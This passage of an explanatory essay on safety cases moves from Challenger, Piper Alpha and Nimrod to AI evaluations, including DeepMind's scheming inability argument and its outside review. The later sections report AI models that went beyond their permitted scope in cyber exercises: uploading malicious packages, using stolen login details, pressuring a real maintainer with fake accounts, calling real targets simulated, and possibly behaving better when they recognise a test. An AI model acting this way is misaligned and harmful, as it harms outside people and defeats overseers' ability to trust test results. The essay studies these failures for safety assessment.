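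This is a good answer to the charge of incompetence. Tufte is still probably right that the full record would have been more persuasive than the charts the engineers sent. But even a perfect graph would have had no data below 53°F, and the managers would still have had to guess what would happen at 26°F. The quality of the charts mattered so much only because the engineers had to prove the danger. If Marshall had asked for evidence that the joint would work at 26°F, the lack of data would have counted against launching.

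Hindsight also makes both decisions look worse. Inquiries study the warnings that came true, and nobody has counted how often managers overruled an engineer's concern before a flight and the crew came home safely. If engineers raised unproven concerns before most flights, stopping for each one would have grounded the shuttle. Columbia's managers could also say that the engineers had found no threat. On 27 January several engineers, including the NASA engineer who helped lead the analysis, agreed with that conclusion, although most still wanted the photographs.

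However, the engineers were asking for little. Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch, though its later limit of 53°F could have meant a longer delay. Photographing Columbia would have interrupted some experiments while the crew turned the shuttle. Anyone could have weighed the delay or the interruption against the possible loss of seven people at the time.

### A danger that somebody had named

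In both accidents, engineers had suggested a danger that nobody had demonstrated. Boisjoly had named the part, explained how cold would affect it, and shown photographs of the soot. Columbia's engineers had film of the foam hitting the wing, and they had identified the carbon panels as one of the places where damage would be most serious. The accidents are therefore poor examples of a system being deadly even when nobody can think of how it would fail, though people sometimes cite them as proof that this can happen.

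A specific warning backed by physical evidence should make a manager more worried from the start, because it raises the probability of danger. A hurried, unsuccessful attempt to prove the danger barely lowers that probability again. If nobody has suggested any danger, the case for caution has to come from what is known about similar systems and how thoroughly people have searched.

A manager who receives a specific warning also knows what to check. NASA could have waited for warmer weather while Thiokol tested a cold joint, and it could have photographed the wing. When nobody has named a danger, no single test or photograph can show whether the system is safe.

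## How a safety case argues for safety directly

With a safety case, the developer has to show that going ahead is safe, whereas before both shuttle accidents engineers had to show that it was dangerous. The developer also has to write out the whole argument so that other people can look for a step that fails.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

In 1965, the British nuclear industry became the first to adopt safety cases, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a wider change in regulation. Regulators began to set goals and leave operators to show how they would meet them, instead of checking that operators complied with detailed rules. Operators know their own plant best, and detailed rules go out of date when technology changes quickly.

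The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Explosions and fires killed 167 people. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*, the disaster would not have happened if workers had properly isolated the pump, for example by inserting a solid plate in the pipe.

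A Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, held a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990). A new rule about isolating pumps would have dealt with the immediate cause, but Cullen found wider failings in how the company managed safety. In Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he recalls that there was no procedure for shift handovers and that staff often ignored the permit system for maintenance work.

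Cullen's central recommendation became law in 1992. Operators now had to show that they had recognised an installation's hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Enforcement moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Britain's railways also adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and the country extended them to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

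### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also needs a context, which is the use and setting the claim covers.

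A very small safety case for a petrol tank might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The tank is safe enough to fill by pipeline |
| Context | This depot only; petrol only; an operator on duty whenever the pump runs |
| Argument | We have identified all the hazards, and each one is under control |
| Claim 1 | We have identified all the hazards |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Records of a hazard study; accident reports from similar depots |
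| Claim 2 | Overfilling is under control |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Tests of a switch that shuts the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full |
| Claim 3 | Leaks are under control |
| Evidence for claim 3 | Pressure tests; inspections of the wall around the tank |

Claim 1 is the weak point. An engineer can test the switch and inspect the wall, but nobody can inspect the hazards missing from a list. The only possible evidence for claim 1 is a description of how people searched for hazards, so it is only as strong as that search. The evidence for the other two claims doesn't cover hazards the team missed. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone steps in the process.

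The same step appears in safety cases for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sketches one for an advanced AI system. The sketch lists two hazardous events, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive behaviour by the AI, followed by "etc". A separate item covers confidence that the list is complete. A sketch can leave the list open, but a finished case needs a justification for treating it as complete.

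### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing safety cases. The claims at each step should logically guarantee the claim above them, and the writers of the safety case must mark any step where they don't. The writers must also separate what a test measured from what they want to conclude. For example, the useful claim about a switch is that it will work when the tank is about to overflow, and the writers must explain why this follows from the switch having worked in all 300 tests.

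Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence using measures such as the likelihood ratio. A switch that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 300 tests in a row about 97% of the time, while one that fails once in 100 would do so only 5% of the time. A clean result therefore favours the better switch by about 20 to 1. But if the technician ran the tests by pressing a button that closes the valve without moving the float, a tank with a stuck float would pass as easily as one with a working float. The tests would then be no evidence that the float works.

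Reviewers raise doubts like this one as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step of the argument or the evidence under it. The authors must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk, which they may do only if the risk is negligible. For the tank, the record might include:

| Defeater | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The test button doesn't move the float | Technicians have repeated the tests by lifting the float | Refuted |
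| A power cut could disable the switch | The valve closes by itself when the power fails | Refuted |
| An earthquake could break the switch and the valve together | Earthquakes that strong are extremely rare here | Accepted as a residual risk |

The refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the authors dealt with it.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. But they also describe this demanding standard as being unable to conceive of any such information. By that wording, a safety case passes its final test if its reviewers can't imagine a problem.

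Reviewers who check an argument step by step will probably think of more problems than people who ask what could go wrong with a whole system. The students who judged why a car wouldn't start overlooked familiar causes when nothing reminded them, and each step of a written argument serves as a reminder. Even so, the review is still a search for defeaters, and the value of finding no more of them depends on the search's detection rate.

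### Confidence from removing doubts

Assurance 2.0 also allows what Bloomfield and Rushby call eliminative argumentation, in which people refute the claim that the system is unsafe instead of confirming that it is safe. This method relies on eliminative induction, which goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon. People become more confident in a conclusion as they rule out the reasons it might be wrong. A doctor reasons this way when she suspects one of four illnesses and rules out three.

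The method's weakness is that nobody can rule out a doubt that isn't on the list. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, with 15 percentage points from causes that reviewers have listed and 5 from causes they haven't. If they rule out listed causes that account for half of the 15 points, the chance falls to 13.5%. If they rule out all the listed causes, it falls to 5.9%, and no further work on the list can lower it.

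Counting refuted doubts can also mislead readers, because trivial doubts are easy to add. The safety researcher Tim Kelly gave a similar warning about the diagrams in safety cases, which can be large and colourful enough to make readers overconfident. The number of boxes in a diagram does not indicate how good the argument is.

Some arguments avoid the problem because they don't depend on a list of causes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. An engineer can point out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for such an explosion, whatever goes wrong. This is much more convincing than listing the ways it might happen and arguing that each is very unlikely. Similarly, a wide enough overflow pipe to a safe basin protects a petrol tank from overfilling even if nobody foresaw the cause.

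### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion, because people who write or review a safety case tend to notice evidence that supports it (confirmation bias).

For the petrol tank, a second team might start from the claim "this tank will probably overflow within ten years" and try to support it. They read the maintenance logs and talk to the night shift to find a way the tank could overflow and evidence that it could really happen. They learn that the switch often trips too early, and that operators have been disconnecting it towards the end of each delivery. Although the first team had shown that the switch works, the second team finds this problem by looking for reasons the tank might overflow.

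If the second team finds nothing, the operator's own case still has to be convincing, especially if the team had little time or access, or a reason to be lenient with the depot. The Challenger engineers were in a worse position than this team, because NASA launched the shuttle when the engineers couldn't prove the danger.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when an expert claims that a risk is extremely small. The expert's figure is the probability of harm if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, a reader must also consider the possibility that the argument is flawed:

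P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The overall risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

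Almost all of this risk comes from the second term, so it hardly matters whether the report's estimate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

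Assuming a 0.1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives may depend on it.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so the reader should return to the risk they would have estimated without it. If that was one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk in the example would be only two in a billion. People who agree on the formula can therefore reach very different answers.

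Some critics say this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but with a new technology people must first decide whether a disaster is plausible, which again depends partly on what they can imagine.

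### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year.

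That analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

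For the LHC, physicists gave three arguments. Any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would also keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they could lose their charge, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. All three would have to fail before the black holes could do harm. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. They share some of the same physics, so the real figure is probably higher.

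Ord and colleagues praised this approach but thought that the safety report should not settle the question. They calculated that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, though a physicist could reasonably reply that they had no good argument for a higher one.

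### The reaction that the Castle Bravo team left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers assumed that only one would react, according to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, but the other, lithium-7, reacted too.

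Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were leading experts, and they knew that a mistake could be disastrous. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's theory, in its model of the particular system, and in its calculations. The designers had an adequate theory of nuclear reactions, but their model of the bomb left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Anyone who checked their arithmetic would have confirmed the wrong answer. Even without knowing about the reaction, the planners could have protected the islanders by evacuating the nearby atolls in case the prediction was wrong.

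### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, was scathing about the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. According to excerpts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the document took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was "riddled with errors". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But it had a history of fuel leaks during that time, which people had come to accept as normal.

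*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the RAF's own air and ground crews had no part in preparing the safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. Officials signed off the document during a PowerPoint presentation, when about 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been properly dealt with. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, although fuel ran close to hot pipes there.

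A longer hazard list would not have been enough to save this aircraft, because the safety case also left listed hazards unresolved. Assurance 2.0 does not allow a case to be called finished with so many doubts open. But officials who sign a document without asking about open risks might ignore that rule too.

### Critics and defenders

Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases in general, including that they were too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The most serious fault was that the people writing them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and didn't ask why it might not be. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, similarly argued in 2011 that asking engineers to make a case for safety encourages confirmation bias, and that they should try to show that the system is unsafe.

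Safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident in a system without providing much evidence about whether it is safe. This happens when the work would have produced the same reassuring result for a dangerous system. A consultant who would write "acceptably safe" at the end of any report provides no evidence by writing it, though it may still reassure the client.

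Defenders accept much of this. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected that idea. Habli and colleagues say the approach's greatest strength is that it makes people think about safety, and that without that thinking it can become a paper exercise.

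This reply is plausible, but if a defender counts every safety case that precedes an accident as a misuse of the method, no accident can count against the method. The defence is stronger when it names faults that an inspector could have found before the accident. For example, an inspector could have counted the Nimrod's open risks, or asked mechanics whether anyone had consulted them.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose another remedy in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that tight deadlines and AI-written documents will produce safety cases that nobody really understands. Under their proposal, the decision-maker would have to show that they can explain the argument, predict what the system will do and challenge weak points. The decision-maker would also have to list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues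 have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues support them, but acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, and that critics are right to point out the lack of robust evidence.

It is hard to tell whether safety cases reduce accidents, because industries usually adopt them after a disaster, along with many other changes. After Piper Alpha, offshore oil also got a new regulator and more than 100 other recommendations, so a later improvement could have come from any of them. Major accidents are also rare. Suppose the old rules would have led to a disaster like Piper Alpha every 25 years on average. Even if the new rules achieved nothing, there would be a 30% chance of going 30 years without one.

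Near misses could provide an answer sooner. In 2018 the HSE said that some offshore operators had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years and had to reduce gas leaks, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. Safety cases had not solved the problem, though the operators might have done worse without them. Researchers could learn more by comparing gas leak rates at similar installations with and without safety cases.

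### Safety cases with an incomplete hazard list

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI have so far mostly argued that a system is safe to release because the developer tested it and found no problems. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that a few test flights without a crash would not be enough to show it is safe. They want AI developers to identify hazards from the start and to show how they reduced each risk during training, at release and afterwards.

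Lee and colleagues doubt that AI developers can list all the hazards in advance, because people discover many of a system's abilities only after training it. They propose a kind of safety case that admits this. It has four main parts:

- The main claim covers only a stated type of task, in a stated setting, with stated controls.
- The developer shows that the controls work, for example by limiting what the system can access and how fast it can act.
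- For each hazard found so far, the developer explains the cause, describes the fix, and shows by testing that the remaining risk is below a limit.
- The developer keeps searching, adds the results to the case, and decides in advance which findings will trigger a review.

A safety case is more honest if it doesn't claim to list every hazard, but its parts offer different kinds of protection. Testing a fix limits the risk from a hazard the developer already knows about. Only controls protect people from hazards nobody has found, and only if they work whatever the system does. For example, an AI system that can't send anything over a network can't attack other computers that way, even if it has hacking skills its developer never noticed. A filter that blocks known kinds of harmful request doesn't guarantee protection from unknown hazards.

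The developer could also use the Good–Turing estimate to track how often tests still reveal new kinds of hazard, though the result applies to real use only if people use the system much as the testers did.

Lee and colleagues have not yet shown how well this kind of safety case works in practice. Their case study is about an AI system that helps score bids for government contracts. It uses a different pattern, which compares the system's consistency with that of human reviewers.

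## What it shows when an AI system passes its safety tests

Because AI developers can't list every hazard in advance, they rely heavily on tests when deciding whether to release a new model. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. If the system can't do it, the developer may make an inability argument, which is the argument that a system is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm.

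Inability arguments are attractive because if a system can't cause a harm, nobody has to establish whether it would choose to.

### From a failed task to a safe release

Suppose a model tries to break into a practice network and fails. To conclude that the model is safe to release, its developer needs four things to be true:

1. The test resembles the real danger. If real networks are easier to break into than the practice one, the model's failure proves little.
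2. The elicitation was good enough. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the best performance a system is capable of. A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed when testers give it 50 attempts and better software.
3. Release adds nothing that changes the result. Users may connect the model to tools that the testers didn't have, and they will use it far more often.
4. The dangers on the developer's list are the ones that matter. A model that can't hack might still help somebody commit fraud.

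Any of these can be false even if the testers recorded the result correctly. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. The other 34% is the chance that the test supports the release less than the developer thinks, not the chance that the model is dangerous.

When a model scores well, developers already take into account how poorly the test resembles real work. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on those models, the best runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of AI research tasks scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. DeepMind expected AI systems to match people especially early on such short tasks that need little context, so it had set its alert threshold above the human level and did not treat these scores as alarming. This is reasonable, but a developer who discounts a high score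 because a test is unlike real work should be equally willing to discount a low one.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in use inside the company, could not cause severe harm this way even if it had such aims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise the reasoning:

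- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here means evading oversight unnoticed as well as the most skilled humans could. DeepMind set the bar this high because it believes ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. Situational awareness means working out and using facts about one's own deployment, and DeepMind required only a basic level of it.

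The argument still works if the model has one of the two abilities, so an error in one set of tests would not be enough to defeat it. But both sets could easily be wrong together, for instance if poor elicitation made the model look weak on both abilities.

One of the stealth tests put the model in charge of customer support tickets. It could resolve more of them by cheating, as long as an overseer didn't catch it. In a situational awareness test, the model might have to turn off a filter on swear words before it could write an angry email. *Gemini 2.5* gives the results over 50 trials:

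| Tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of the 11 situational awareness tests | 0% |
| The situational awareness test on which it did best | 42% |
| 3 of the 5 stealth tests | Low |
| The other 2 stealth tests | About 44% and 35%, similar to humans |

DeepMind concluded that the model was not yet good enough at either to undermine human control significantly. It also noted that the model often failed to reason through its situation and find a credible strategy.

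By the rule of three, a model that never succeeds in 50 trials could still succeed up to about 6% of the time. A model that works inside a company all day has many more than 50 opportunities, though a failed attempt might alert somebody. Outside groups also tested an early version of DeepMind's model, but not the version it released. One group judged that the early version was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

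### Four person-months of outside review

Barrett and colleagues had six people work on the DeepMind case for about a day a week each over three months. They compared likelihoods to judge how strongly the test results support each claim.

| Claim | How strongly the tests support it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderately |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weakly |
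| Current models do not reliably behave in the ways that the situational awareness tests measure | Moderately |
| They lack the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weakly |

Weak support means a model with the dangerous ability would have failed the tasks in these tests almost as often as a model without it. The reviewers did not publish estimates of these likelihoods because they considered any such estimate highly subjective.

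One reason for the low ratings is that the 11 situational awareness tests are less varied than they seem. In nine of them, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers count the 11 as about three distinct tests, because similar tests add little evidence to one another. Most of the tests also lasted a single session, so they could not reveal awareness that builds up through memory. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. One of the other three is a long strategic task, which a model could fail because it plans badly, even if it is good at hiding things.

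Passing the tests is also weak evidence of safety because DeepMind mainly tested the model itself, whereas employees would use a larger system that includes memory, tools, permissions and instructions. The instructions may tell the model much of what it would otherwise have to work out about its situation. A model given this information can cause harm with less situational awareness of its own than DeepMind tested for.

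The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in damage in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it, and a model with access to a similarly powerful system might be able to make such a change too.

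DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, while its argument was about scheming. But reviewers who miss an honest mistake could also miss a deliberate one that looks honest, so the examples still weaken the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues adopted as the threshold for severe economic harm. They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind's paper didn't define the term. The paper also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

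None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers did not try to show that. They praised DeepMind for making a clear claim, designing and publishing thoughtful tests, and being more open about possible flaws than most developers. DeepMind itself had listed several of the defeaters, including that an AI system can act faster than people can check its work and that the human scores came from very few people. Barrett and colleagues consider the gaps typical of the field.

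They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. That may be harsh, but in *Gemini 2.5* DeepMind cited its tests as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low, so outsiders had good reason to check how well the tests supported that claim.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

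A test can resemble real use perfectly and still miss a dangerous behaviour, because real use involves far more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in ten million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of revealing this, but a billion queries would produce about 100 harmful answers. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers in a test are compatible with as many as three million harmful ones in a billion.

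Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from each query. A tester normally records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. They instead estimated the probability that it would give one, which can be above zero even if the model almost always refuses. If the probabilities for *n* queries are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

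A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for most of this risk, so the method forecasts how high the highest probabilities will be in a larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on a regular pattern in which, if the riskiest query in a set has a 10⁻ᵏ chance of producing a harmful answer, *k* shrinks by about the same proportion each time the set grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance (*k* = 6), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (*k* = 4). If *k* keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A tester who sent each of the first 100 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

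The researchers tried this on Anthropic's older Claude models, with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They underestimated the riskiest query about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. That is still a problem for a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe.

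Jones and colleagues showed that the method works for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, but predicting what happens over a billion uses from a thousand tests means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of queries as testers, which isn't true of people who keep changing their requests until one succeeds.

### Incidents that the tests did not predict

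In 2026 several AI models did real damage during tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

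Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it later built one, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

The tests missed this behaviour because none of them recreated the situation that brought it out, not because it was rare. At a rate of 80%, two runs of the right exercise would have had a 96% chance of revealing it. The existing tests had a detection rate close to zero, so running them many more times would not have helped. The right exercise was much easier to design after the incident, and Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

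The incidents are weaker evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary use. The models had been told to carry out a cyberattack, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how a developer can check its own detection rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

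Finding the four known incidents again shows that the search can detect real incidents, which makes it more reassuring that it found no others. But a search that misses about half of all incidents could still find all four by chance, and unfamiliar kinds of incident might be harder to spot than these.

### Models that knew the right answer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had an incident in July 2026 while testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating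 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the incident for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the task from just before the attack and had another program simulate the internet, so that nothing the model did could affect anyone. Each time, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

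After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers found a similar gap in five of the six other models they tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap partly depended on the wording of the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models.

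A developer who tests a model's judgement by asking it questions could therefore get the right answers from a model that later acts wrongly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training may have affected how Mythos 5 answers direct questions more than how it behaves during long, difficult tasks, but they could not confirm this without details of the training. The explicit instruction did prevent most of the attacks, so what the model read had some effect on its behaviour.

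### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would elsewhere. As with the inspectors' machines, passing a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems lowers a 20% chance of danger to 2.4%. But if half of all dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of all dangerous systems, and passing lowers the chance only to 12%.

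Järviniemi and colleagues measured awareness in a larger evaluation, with 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and eight models. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
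| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved greatly from Mythos 5 to the later Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from behaving better and how much from recognising tests better.

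A model's written reasoning may also understate its awareness. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of conduct. Some of these answers may be guesses prompted by the question, so the true level of awareness during the task could be anywhere between the two figures.

A model can also suspect that its environment is fake without suspecting that its conduct is being tested, and this may make it behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. A model that attacks people it believes are simulated might not attack real ones, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated while it was attacking them in July. The researchers therefore recommend treating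 bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its environment is simulated.

Anthropic has some evidence that the improvement is partly genuine. In its September assessment, it found that training a model more on appropriate behaviour made it less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing with the task. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in UK AISI's scenarios. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both sets of figures may be accurate. Someone who had seen only one set would judge the models' safety very differently from someone who had seen only the other.

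Even a good result on a careful test can leave this doubt. When UK AISI tested whether two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research, neither attempted it without prompting. The institute called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that models would never do so, because it had tried only a few scenarios and the models might have recognised the test. In one of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. A test for sabotaging research would not detect that kind of misconduct.

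### When passing a test is good evidence

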